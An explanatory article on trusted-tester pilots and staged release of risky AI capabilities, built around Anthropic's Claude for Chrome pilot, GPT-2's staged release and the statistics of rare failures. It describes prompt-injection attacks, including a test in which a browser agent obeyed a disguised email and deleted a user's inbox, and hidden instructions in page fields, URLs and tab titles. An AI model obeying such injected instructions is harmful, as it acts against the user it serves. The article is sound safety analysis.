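# Trusted-tester pilots for risky AI capabilities: choosing low-stakes users and learning from their use

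## What a trusted-tester pilot is

A trusted-tester pilot is a limited release of an unfinished or risky AI capability to chosen outside users, so that the developer can learn what it must change before a wider release. The testers use the system for their own work. The developer watches what goes wrong, changes the model or its safeguards, and then decides whether to let more people in. A pilot is one form of staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and decides between steps whether to continue. The last step is general availability, when any of the product's ordinary customers can use the system.

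The best-documented case began on 26 August 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered a browser agent to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. This one is an extension for the Chrome browser. When asked to schedule a meeting or file an expense report, it looks at the page on the screen, clicks buttons and fills in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* invited applications through a waiting list, and eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) reported that the Max plan cost up to $200 a month. On launch day the software blogger Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, credited Anthropic with spending most of its announcement on the dangers. Two days earlier he had written that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed". If he is right, a pilot cannot lead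 to a safe product, though it can show how bad the flaw is.

### How a pilot differs from other tests

| | Who takes part | What it can find | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The developer's own staff | Faults that show up in the staff's work | The staff and the company |
| Red-teaming | People or programs that attack the system on the developer's behalf | Weaknesses an attacker could exploit | Usually nobody, if the accounts and data are dummies |
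| Ordinary beta test | Customers willing to try unfinished software | Crashes, confusing screens, missing features | Customers, mostly in lost time |
| Trusted-tester pilot | Outsiders whom the developer has chosen | Failures and attacks that arise in real use | The testers, and people whose data they hold |
| Trusted-access programme | Verified users, for as long as the scheme runs | Less, since its main aim is use | Outsiders, if a user turns the capability on them |

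The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates internal deployment, for a developer's own use, from external deployment, to private customers or the public. Even a small pilot is external deployment. Anthropic's staff used early versions of the browser agent for calendars, email drafts and expense reports before any customer did. The company then moved to a pilot because staff could not reproduce the range of requests people make, the sites they visit or the forms of malicious content they encounter. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found too little public information to tell whether companies stage access among their own employees.

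Red-teaming produces many attacks, but only ones the team has thought of. Pilot users may encounter others, though they may also go a long time without encountering any attacks at all.

A pilot is harder to distinguish from a beta test because the two look alike from outside. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a training system for emergency call-takers whose developers began with 18 workstations and then extended it incrementally to wider groups, collecting user reports as they went. Their beta stage checked stability and usability. Developers can pilot a risky capability in the same way, but they are testing whether the system will hurt someone, so they should choose users differently. Product labels don't determine whether a release is a pilot or a beta test. Anthropic called its 1,000-user stage a "research preview" and didn't use the word "beta"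 until November 2025, when it opened the extension to every Max subscriber while warning that nobody had solved the security problem.

A trusted-access programme, a standing scheme that gives verified users capabilities the public cannot have, differs mainly in having no planned end.

### From closed to open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at the generative AI systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 and arranged their release methods in six levels:

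- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
- Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps and uses the time between them for research and monitoring.
- Hosted: users reach the model through a website or app while it runs on the developer's servers.
- Cloud or API access: users' own programs send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API).
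- Downloadable: users get a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, but not every other component.
- Fully open: users get everything, including training data and code.

More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but they give the developer less control over how people use the system. Solaiman treats gating, which means selecting who gets access, as a further choice that a developer can combine with several of these levels. Anthropic's pilot was staged, gated and hosted. Gating restricts access much more reliably when the model stays on the developer's servers. In 2022, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, tried to offer a hosted version before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

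A system's place on this scale only partly determines who will use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that cost, technical ease and usefulness matter as much as formal availability. In the browser pilot, the subscription price narrowed the pool before Anthropic chose anyone. But installing an extension takes no technical skill, so the pool could still include people who might misjudge what it was doing.

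*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why hosting matters so much. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the model. The developer can then limit use, and users cannot remove the limits by modifying or rebuilding the model. Shevlane doubts that publishing only part of the information can achieve the same thing, because no part of it enables only the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output and so published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Without that code, people could not use the chatbot at all, but anyone who found a substitute had full use of it.

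Hosting lets a developer monitor use, change the rules or the system, and revoke access, and a pilot depends on all three. Without monitoring, the developer learns only what testers choose to report. If it cannot change the system centrally, the faulty version stays in circulation even after the developer finds the fault. If it cannot revoke access, it cannot end a pilot that is going badly.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that giving everyone a copy lets users do as they like with it without giving them a say over common rules. That is a fair answer about what could happen, but in practice the developer of a pilot usually picks the testers, collects the evidence and decides what to publish. *On the Opportunities and Risks of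 Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose early users, partly because testers may otherwise fear losing access if they share unflattering results.

### The precedent of GPT-2

Staged release became a public controversy in AI in 2019, over the language model GPT-2. In February, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the full model for fear that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI instead released a much smaller version with 124 million parameters (weights), followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Smaller versions wrote less convincing text, so the early releases were less dangerous.

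OpenAI said the intervals between stages would give people time to assess the models, discuss their social effects and judge the impact of each stage before the next. It also shared larger versions with selected partners before publishing them. By August, OpenAI had four research partners studying how readily readers believe machine-written disinformation, how extremists could use the model, what biases it had, and how well software could detect its output.

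When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that readers rated the model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the previous version. The narrow gap made the company more inclined to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9 per cent. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this is weak support for releasing a stronger model, because only the smaller ones had been publicly available until then.

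*The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) described a research community divided over how OpenAI released GPT-2. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained in February 2019 that OpenAI had published a list of dangers without rigorously assessing them, had let journalists but not academics try the full model, and had made a decision on its own that called for wider consultation. Others thought the caution was pointless. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts that two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious actor could do the same. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

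EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the phrase means keeping a software flaw quiet until its maker has fixed it, and EFF pointed out that no maker could fix the public's exposure to fake text. The objection is much weaker for a browser agent, because the company running the pilot makes the product and can fix it before releasing it more widely.

Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because anyone could download and alter each version and OpenAI could not take any of them back. A modern pilot resembles the partnerships more than the public releases. The idea of expanding access in steps has lasted, though. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists phased access, widened after successful monitoring, among the safety measures developers must consider.

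### Accident risk and misuse risk

Misuse risk is the risk that a user deliberately uses a system to do harm, which was the danger with GPT-2. Accident risk is the risk that a system harms its user or others against the user's wishes, either through its own error or because an outsider has hijacked it. This was the main risk with the browser agent. Many capabilities carry both risks, and what matters for a pilot is which one dominates.

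*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition helps explain why developers choose different testers for different risks. A developer mainly worried about accidents wants testers with a low-stakes setup, meaning that a failure in their accounts, data or work would do little harm and could be undone, because that lowers the severity. A tester's low-stakes setup doesn't protect anyone from misuse, so a developer mainly worried about misuse needs testers whose identity and purposes it can check, which lowers the probability that anyone will try it. Anthropic was guarding against accidents when it asked for testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups.

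### Prompt injection and how developers measure it

The accident that Anthropic feared most was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or email, to make it act against its user. In one of Anthropic's tests before the pilot, a user asked the agent to deal with an inbox. One message, disguised as a notice from the user's employer, contained instructions to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene" and stated that no further confirmation was necessary. The agent followed these instructions and deleted the user's emails. This counts as an accident, despite the attacker's intent, because the user did not want the emails deleted.

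A developer can stop such an attack at several points. The model may refuse by itself, which is part of its model behaviour, meaning what the trained model does before anything around it intervenes. The other defences are safeguards: permissions, requests for confirmation, blocked sites, monitoring and automatic detectors. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in 2026 when the company opened the extension to all its paid plans, describes two kinds of detector. A probe is trained to flag likely attacks in the content that reaches the model. With the mailbox email, a probe would examine the message as the agent opened it and warn the model to treat it with suspicion. A classifier is a separate model that labels content or a planned action as safe or suspect. Anthropic's action classifier would compare the deletion with the user's request and block it if the two did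 not match. Anthropic's safety guide for users, however, calls both detectors classifiers.

Developers measure how well these safeguards work by the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve their aim. A human or automatic judge decides whether each attack succeeded. In Anthropic's tests before the pilot, the rate was 23.6 per cent without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. Even a low rate can matter, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 63 per cent of the time.

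A rate also depends on which attacks the testers chose, how many tries they allowed and what the judge counted as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons fail for this reason, like a medical trial comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They argue that rates should be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each test validly measures its own quantity. Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5 show how large the effect can be. In November 2025, an automated attacker succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time against the model with its newest safeguards. In a later test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, the rate for the same model with the best safeguards from that November was 16.7 per cent.

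## Deciding whether to start, how large and for how long

A pilot exposes outsiders to risk, so a developer needs a question that only outside use can answer. Anthropic wanted to know how its browser agent, an extension, would handle the variety of real use, which staff could not reproduce. It noted that attackers keep inventing new forms of prompt injection, so any fixed set of test attacks goes out of date. The company planned to train later models and classifiers on the unsafe behaviour and new attacks found in the pilot. It also wanted to learn how much control people like to keep over such an agent, so it could design finer permissions.

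Real use also shows how often safeguards interrupt harmless work. Suppose 1 task in 10,000 involves an attack, and a classifier catches every attack but also flags 1 harmless task in 1,000. Users would see about ten false alarms for each real one, and many would learn to click past the warning. A red team can't easily discover this problem, because nearly everything it sends is an attack.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a more general case for working in stages. For what they call mistakes, meaning harm that an AI system causes without knowing that it will, they recommend making the system highly robust, then testing it in many settings and raising the stakes only as developers find and fix problems. Their example is the self-driving car. They would keep AI out of extreme-stakes settings altogether, such as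 the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also expect users collectively to discover abilities that a system's developer has missed.

Staging comes after robust engineering in this scheme and does not replace it. It also relies on the assumption that general capabilities grow without large sudden jumps as developers put in more computing power, data and research, which the paper calls approximate continuity. If a new version differed greatly from the last, what a company learned from the earlier one might not apply. The paper gives staging only a short paragraph because its authors consider severe harm much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or from a system that knowingly acts against its developer's wishes.

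A survey of experts, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), found support for staged deployment as a way to detect problems early and gain time to adapt. Several respondents also saw ways it could fail. Some risks emerge only at large scale or with more diverse users, and people planning serious misuse can wait for the full release. One expert warned that a limited stage could give false assurance if it misses a major risk. The statistics later in this section show how easily a limited stage can miss one.

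### The browser agent's tests before launch

Before the pilot, Anthropic ran a test with 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attack success rate was 23.6 per cent without its new mitigations and 11.2 per cent with them. According to a chart caption in the announcement, the version without the new mitigations still had the company's earlier ones. The 11.2 per cent rate was also below the rate for Computer Use, an older Anthropic capability that worked from the user's screen without the browser interface.

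The new mitigations included revised system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's own) on how the agent should handle sensitive data and requests for sensitive actions. Anthropic also blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content, and had begun to build classifiers to detect suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data.

A separate "challenge" set covered four types of attack specific to browsers. In some, the attacker hid malicious form fields in the underlying structure of a web page, which the agent could read but a person could not see. In others, the attacker put instructions in the web address or tab title. The attack success rate on this set fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

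Anthropic ran all these tests in autonomous mode, an experimental setting in which the agent takes most steps without asking for approval but keeps some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. By default, the agent asks before it takes a high-risk action, so the rates come from a more dangerous configuration than the one most testers would start with.

These figures are less precise than they look. If Anthropic had run each of the 123 cases once, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a rate of about 11 per cent would be roughly 7 to 18 per cent. No whole number of successes out of 123 gives 11.2 per cent, so the company must have repeated or weighted the cases, or used a different number of them. Its announcement doesn't say which. Cases within a scenario also resemble each other, so they provide less information than 123 unrelated attacks would. The zero on the challenge set calls for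 even more caution. It is good evidence that Anthropic fixed some known weaknesses, but the company had aimed its mitigations at those kinds of attack, so the result is weak evidence about attacks it had not yet seen.

### Whether 11.2 per cent was low enough

On the day of the launch, Willison called 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate" and wrote that he could hardly imagine a good case for releasing such an agent without completely reliable protection. Failing one time in nine is more serious under attack than when software fails at random, because an attacker can keep trying.

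There are three replies to Willison: the group was small, the agent asked for confirmation, and Anthropic blocked some dangerous sites.

The total harm depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose, for illustration, that each user gives the agent 5 tasks a day and that 1 task in 10,000 encounters an attack. With a million users, attackers would make 500 attempts a day, and at a success rate of 11.2 per cent, about 56 would succeed. With 1,000 users, one attack would succeed about every 18 days. But keeping the group small does not protect a tester who encounters an attack, or that tester's correspondents, who never agreed to take part.

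Confirmations should lower the risk to each person, but Anthropic had not published a measurement of how much. Its examples of actions that need approval were publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data, but not deleting email, which was the harm in its best-known test. Confirmations also work only if people read them and understand what they are approving, and Willison doubted that ordinary users can make good decisions about these risks. His doubt may apply even to careful users, because a person who has approved forty harmless actions has little reason to examine the next one closely, and an attacker may have written the agent's request to look normal.

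Blocking financial sites removes one direct route to a serious loss, but an agent that can read a user's inbox may also be able to read password-reset messages for accounts on those sites. The blocks may also be among the mitigations already reflected in the 11.2 per cent figure, in which case subtracting their effect would count it twice.

Willison's objection is decisive against general availability, and Anthropic itself said it wanted the rates much closer to zero before releasing the extension more widely. The objection is weaker against a pilot of 1,000 people. If the testers have little to lose in the accounts that the agent can reach, and understand that attacks on it often work, one successful attack every few weeks could be acceptable in return for learning what real attacks look like. If they connect their main inbox and trust the agent because a well-known company made it, the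 harm is much greater. Whether to start therefore depends at least as much on who the testers are as on how often attacks succeed.

### Alternatives to a pilot

A company that isn't ready to start an outside pilot can keep testing the system among its staff for longer. Employees are easier to brief, and the company can examine their accounts when something goes wrong. But they tend to use the same tools and websites, so additional weeks of testing add little variety. A failure may also do more damage with employees than with outsiders, because the inbox of someone at an AI company can contain source code, unreleased plans and customers' data.

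Going straight to a wider release would bring in more users and more attacks. VentureBeat contrasted Anthropic's 1,000 users with OpenAI's release of its Operator agent in January 2025 to everyone on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, and with Microsoft's release of similar abilities to business customers that April. Anthropic cited the arrival of such agents as a reason for urgency. That argument has some merit, because work on defences can help people who build other agents. But the arrival of other agents doesn't make Anthropic's own agent safer, and every company in a race can cite its competitors as a reason to hurry.

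The company could also hold the system back from general release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison of the model with the earlier Opus 4.6. Starting from flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Willison, who had doubted that anyone could build a safe browser agent, thought the caution was warranted and the extra time for defenders a reasonable trade-off.

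Holding a model back leaves its developer with no evidence about how safeguards would work in public. Anthropic decided to try them on a weaker model first. In its 7 April announcement, it said it would launch new safeguards with a coming Opus model that did not pose the same level of risk, and refine them there. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4.7 to all its customers, describing it as the first model in the plan. The safeguards automatically detect and block requests that suggest prohibited or high-risk uses in cybersecurity. Security professionals with legitimate work could apply to a verification programme. During training, Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's cyber skills while leaving its other skills intact.

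In this approach, the developer gives a less risky system to everyone, rather than a risky system to a few people as in the usual pilot. OpenAI had done something similar with the smaller versions of GPT-2, but the purpose in 2026 was to test the safeguards as well as the model. With so many users, the developer sees many attempts to get round the safeguards and a wide range of legitimate requests that they wrongly block, which it can't see in a small pilot.

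The main doubt is whether the lessons carry over to a more capable model. An attacker has less reason to spend weeks defeating the safeguards on Opus 4.7 than on a model that can find serious flaws by itself. A weaker model may also fail at a harmful task even when the safeguard misses the request, which could hide the miss from anyone who looks only for actual damage. Training the model to have weaker cyber skills makes the trial safer but its lessons less likely to carry over. Soon after the release, ITPro also reported that a determined attacker may still get a model to use a skill it has but refuses to use, and that outsiders had yet to test how well the safeguards worked.

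When Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to more organisations, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June 2026, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the model would pass certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to less capable models instead of answering them itself. Two months is a short time to learn from a weaker model, and it is unclear how much the Opus 4.7 trial contributed to this design.

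Trying a weaker model makes most sense when the danger is misuse, because a less skilled model gives a hostile user less help. It would have done little for the browser agent, since a less capable model can delete an inbox just as thoroughly and may be easier to deceive. For accident risk, a closer equivalent is to keep the same model but restrict what it can do, for example by letting the agent read pages and draft replies but not send or delete anything. The developer then learns how often attacks mislead the agent, while most attacks can do no damage.

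### What a quiet pilot can show

Suppose that a company starts a pilot and nothing bad happens. How much should this reassure anyone? If a failure has probability *p* on each task and the tasks are independent, the chance that all *n* tasks pass without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean record. The limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

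Anthropic, for example, did not publish the number of trials for its challenge set. The smallest number that can produce a rate of 35.7 per cent is 14, with 5 successes. If Anthropic then saw no successes in 14 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 19 per cent. (The approximation 3/*n*, which is slightly too high for small samples, gives 21 per cent.) With no successes in 140 trials, the limit would be about 2 per cent.

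Suppose 1,000 testers in a pilot each give the agent 5 tasks a day for 30 days, for a total of 150,000 tasks. If the company sees no incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate is 3/150,000, or 1 in 50,000 tasks. If the company then released the agent to a million such users, they would give it 5 million tasks a day and, at that upper limit, suffer 100 incidents a day.

The table shows how quickly a pilot of this kind loses sight of rarer failures.

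| Failures per task | Chance that the 30-day pilot has at least one | Days that 1,000 testers need for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Less than 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 78% | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14% | 600 |

A pilot is therefore very good at finding common faults. If the agent regularly misreads a popular calendar or sends a draft when asked only to save it, the developer will have many examples within days. A fault that occurs once in a million tasks will probably not appear during the month, yet a million users would encounter it about five times a day.

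Prompt injection is harder to assess because the agent must first encounter an attack. If 1 task in 10,000 contains one, the pilot's 150,000 tasks will include about 15 attacks. If each has a 10 per cent chance of success, there is still a 21 per cent chance that none will succeed (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21). If each has a 1 per cent chance, that figure rises to 86 per cent. A month without a successful attack is therefore likely if the agent is robust, but also quite possible if it is ten times easier to hijack.

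If 15 attacks all failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be 18 per cent, which is higher than the 11.2 per cent Anthropic had measured before its pilot began. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent, a company would need about 300 attacks without a success. At 1 attack in 10,000 tasks, that would require 3 million tasks, or 600 days of use by 1,000 testers.

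Red-teaming has to measure how often attacks succeed. For its published comparison in November 2025, Anthropic used between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts for each combination of model and safeguards. The hypothetical pilot would take at least 12 years to encounter as many attacks. Anthropic's automated attacker also adapted, combining techniques known to work and trying up to 100 times in each test environment. Even so, the company said that a success rate of 1 per cent "still represents meaningful risk". Besides exposing any unfamiliar attacks, the pilot gives some idea of how often attacks occur, which a developer needs along with the success rate to estimate the danger to users.

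A clean record in a real pilot is weaker evidence than the formulas imply, for several reasons. The most basic is that incidents can go unreported. An attacker might make the agent forward a few confidential emails without the user noticing. If the developer detects only half of all incidents, the limit in the example doubles to 1 in 25,000 tasks.

The tasks are also not independent, because the same people repeat them. A tester who asks for a summary of the same inbox every morning generates 30 tasks in a month but tests little that is new. In the extreme case, a failure depends entirely on the user's setup, such as an unusual webmail program, and happens every time in that setup. Each tester then counts as one trial, however often they use the agent. A pilot with no failures has 1,000 trials instead of 150,000, and by the rule of three, up to 3 users in 1,000 could have the dangerous setup.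 Among a million users, that is up to 3,000 people. Most failures will fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Volunteers may also differ from later customers in ways that matter, so even 1,000 independent testers are not a random sample of those customers.

Attackers have less reason to target an agent during a small pilot than after general release. Someone who plants hidden instructions on a website wants visitors whose agents will obey them. When only 1,000 people have the agent, hardly any of the site's visitors will be using it, so writing an attack for it is a waste of effort. With a million users, it may be worth the effort. The number of attacks per task could therefore rise sharply after general release, and the attacks could become better suited to the product. A low attack rate during the pilot is partly a result of the pilot's small size, so a developer shouldn't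 assume it will stay the same after release.

### Forecasting failures that the pilot did not contain

The rule of three uses only one fact about each task, which is whether it failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get more information from the same tasks. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they started from the same problem of scale. A small beta test may produce only safe responses, even if the released model gives some dangerous responses across billions of requests.

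A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same request. Jones and colleagues define a request's *elicitation probability* as the probability that one response to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A request might produce dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts, and a test that tries it once would almost certainly record a refusal. The developer can see that this request is riskier than one with a probability of one in a billion by sampling many responses, or by calculating the probability of a particular response directly from the model.

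The next step is to measure how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of requests grows. Among 100 requests, the riskiest might have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Among 1,000, the riskiest is likely to have a higher one, because a larger set has more chances to include an unusually effective request. Jones and colleagues found that this increase often follows a regular pattern, which they could measure in a small set and extrapolate to a larger one.

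The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They then compare each score with the fraction of requests that score higher. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the logarithm of this fraction should fall along an approximately straight line at the top of the range, under fairly general conditions. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the much smaller fractions that matter in a large release.

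The straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *p*, for the riskiest request, by the same factor. If the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³, then −log *p* has fallen from 4 to 3, or to three-quarters of its earlier value. If the pattern holds, it will fall to 2.25 among 10,000 requests and about 1.69 among 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then produce the unwanted behaviour about 2 per cent of the time, although the developer had tested only 1,000 requests and might never have seen the behaviour.

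The researchers can also estimate the chance of at least one bad response across all *n* requests. They call this the aggregate risk and calculate it as

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

where each request has its own elicitation probability. If all the probabilities were equal, this would be the formula from the quiet pilot. The aggregate risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

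In the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from small samples of these requests and compared them with the results from larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings in which they forecast the riskiest request, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest, underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for theirs. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer may then release something that it should hold back.

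A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, because a forecast of 10 incidents a day could mean 1 or 100. Such a forecast is still better than a clean record with no forecast, but it is too imprecise to justify fine distinctions. It also depends heavily on which ten requests happen to score highest in the test set.

The method is attractive for a pilot because testers supply realistic requests, and Jones and colleagues suggest small beta tests as a source. A developer could replay the pilot's tasks many times in an isolated copy of the browser, where the agent can't do harm, and record how often each one goes wrong. This costs more for an agent than for a chatbot, because every replay may need dozens of steps and a faithful copy of the web pages. The developer would also have to keep testers' data. The paper's experiments used written requests and multiple-choice questions, so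 its error rates may not apply to agents that click through websites.

The method also assumes that requests after release will be like those in the test, only more numerous. The researchers tested increases of up to a thousandfold, equivalent to going from 1,000 users to a million. They did not test attackers who adapt to the model or customers who find new uses for it. Data from a beta test can reduce the mismatch between test and real requests, but it can't show how requests will change later. For prompt injection, the fifteen or so attacks in the invented pilot would be too few to support much of a forecast. A developer would do better to apply the method to the thousands of failed attempts from its red team, to find which came close to succeeding.

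### Choosing a size and a length

Anthropic's announcement gave no calculation for the figure of 1,000 users and set no end date. The company promised only to expand access gradually as its safeguards and confidence improved, and the first stage lasted about three months. A developer can reason more explicitly by setting a lower limit based on what it needs to learn and an upper limit based on the harm it is prepared to cause.

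The lower limit follows from the rule of three. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in *k* tasks, the pilot needs about 3*k* tasks. A company that wants to catch failures as rare as 1 in 50,000 therefore needs about 150,000 tasks. It can estimate the upper limit from its red-team results and a guess about how often attacks occur. Suppose that it would accept two successful attacks over the whole pilot, that 1 task in 10,000 is attacked, and that 11.2 per cent of attacks succeed. The pilot could then run to about 180,000 tasks. At the earlier success rate of 23.6 per cent, it could run to only about 85,000, which is too few to catch failures that rare. If the upper limit is below the lower one, the company should reduce the attack success rate by strengthening the safeguards, or reduce the agent's powers, before it starts.

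The same number of tasks can come from many people over a short time or a few people over a long time. Including more people helps find failures that depend on a user's accounts, websites or habits. A longer pilot is better for finding failures that depend on events, such as a website changing its design, an attacker noticing the product, or a user growing careless with confirmations after the first few weeks. A pilot of 10,000 people over three days would produce the same 150,000 tasks as the invented example but would miss nearly all the failures that depend on such events.

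The company can also admit testers in stages. Fifty testers doing 5 tasks a day would produce 3,000 tasks in 12 days, enough to reveal most faults that occur once in 1,000 tasks. If the company repairs those faults before inviting the other 950 testers, fewer people will be harmed by them. However, clean tasks completed before a substantial repair were run on an earlier version of the system, so the company can include them in its total only if it has good reason to think that the repair introduced no new failures.

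## Choosing testers who can afford a failure

For its browser agent, Anthropic wanted testers who were comfortable with the agent taking actions in Chrome for them and whose setups were not "safety-critical or otherwise sensitive". The company also advised them to start with sites they trusted and to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical sites.

Comfort with letting an agent act matters because a developer learns little from a tester who installs the agent and never lets it click anything. It also suggests that testers understand what they are agreeing to. Someone who expects the agent only to suggest replies may be dismayed when it sends one. But people who trust software too readily are also comfortable, so comfort alone is a poor sign of a good tester.

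The condition about setups limits how much damage a failure can do. A nurse signed in to a hospital's medication records has a safety-critical setup, and so does an engineer who can control a water company's pumps from a browser. "Otherwise sensitive" is vaguer, but it would reasonably cover a journalist whose inbox identifies confidential sources. The condition applies to the setup, not the person, so the nurse could still take part at home, using a browser profile with no access to the hospital's systems. Anthropic's user guide, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, recommends a separate profile like this, without banking, healthcare or government accounts.

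The advice about websites covers cases where an ordinary user does something with serious consequences. A bank may be unable to recover a transfer, a contract can bind the person who signs it, and nobody can make a leaked diagnosis private again. When the pilot began, Anthropic blocked financial services but left testers to avoid legal and medical sites themselves. By the time of the later guide, the agent could open financial sites with the user's permission.

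Anthropic admitted Max subscribers from the waiting list by invitation, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* (2025). Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe any check on what applicants said about their setups. Max costs $100 or $200 a month, so its subscribers can probably absorb a small loss. But many of them presumably pay that much because they use it for work, which makes it more likely that their browsers are signed in to an employer's email, documents and code.

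The waiting list also stopped restricting entry quite early. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* record that the company expanded the group from 1,000 to 10,000 testers on 16 September 2025 and admitted the remaining Max subscribers on the list on 29 September. Every Max subscriber who had joined the list by then therefore had access for the last eight weeks of the three-month preview. If Anthropic made no checks of its own, it was relying on those people to judge their own setups.

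### What other developers ask of early users

Google first offered its web-browsing agent, Project Mariner, only to select "trusted testers", according to Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner* (2024). 9to5Google later reported that Google had opened it to US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan, so people could get access by subscribing instead of being invited, as at Anthropic. Early-access features in Google Cloud, the company's business computing service, are open only to people who sign a Trusted Tester agreement. Its confidentiality terms protect an unfinished product but may also discourage testers from warning anyone outside the group.

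Google's *Computer Use* covers a tool that lets programmers build their own agents, and it advises against using the tool for tasks that involve critical decisions, sensitive data or serious errors that nobody could correct. Anthropic's sentence only implies that errors should be reversible. Google had good reason to say so explicitly, because its *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* lists harm from irreversible actions among the known risks of benign use. Even without an attacker, the model can misread a page or a request and click the wrong button.

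OpenAI left the choice of testers to its customers. Its Atlas browser, which includes an agent, was generally available to consumers but still in beta for organisations, so that they could try it "with low-risk data". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* told them to choose a small pilot group, use non-sensitive test data and avoid production credentials, which are logins to the systems a company uses for its real operations. This guidance is the most practically worded of the four companies'. However, OpenAI switched Atlas on by default for every customer on its Business plan, so staff at those companies could start using the browser before anyone had chosen a pilot group. Customers on the larger Enterprise plan had to switch it on themselves.

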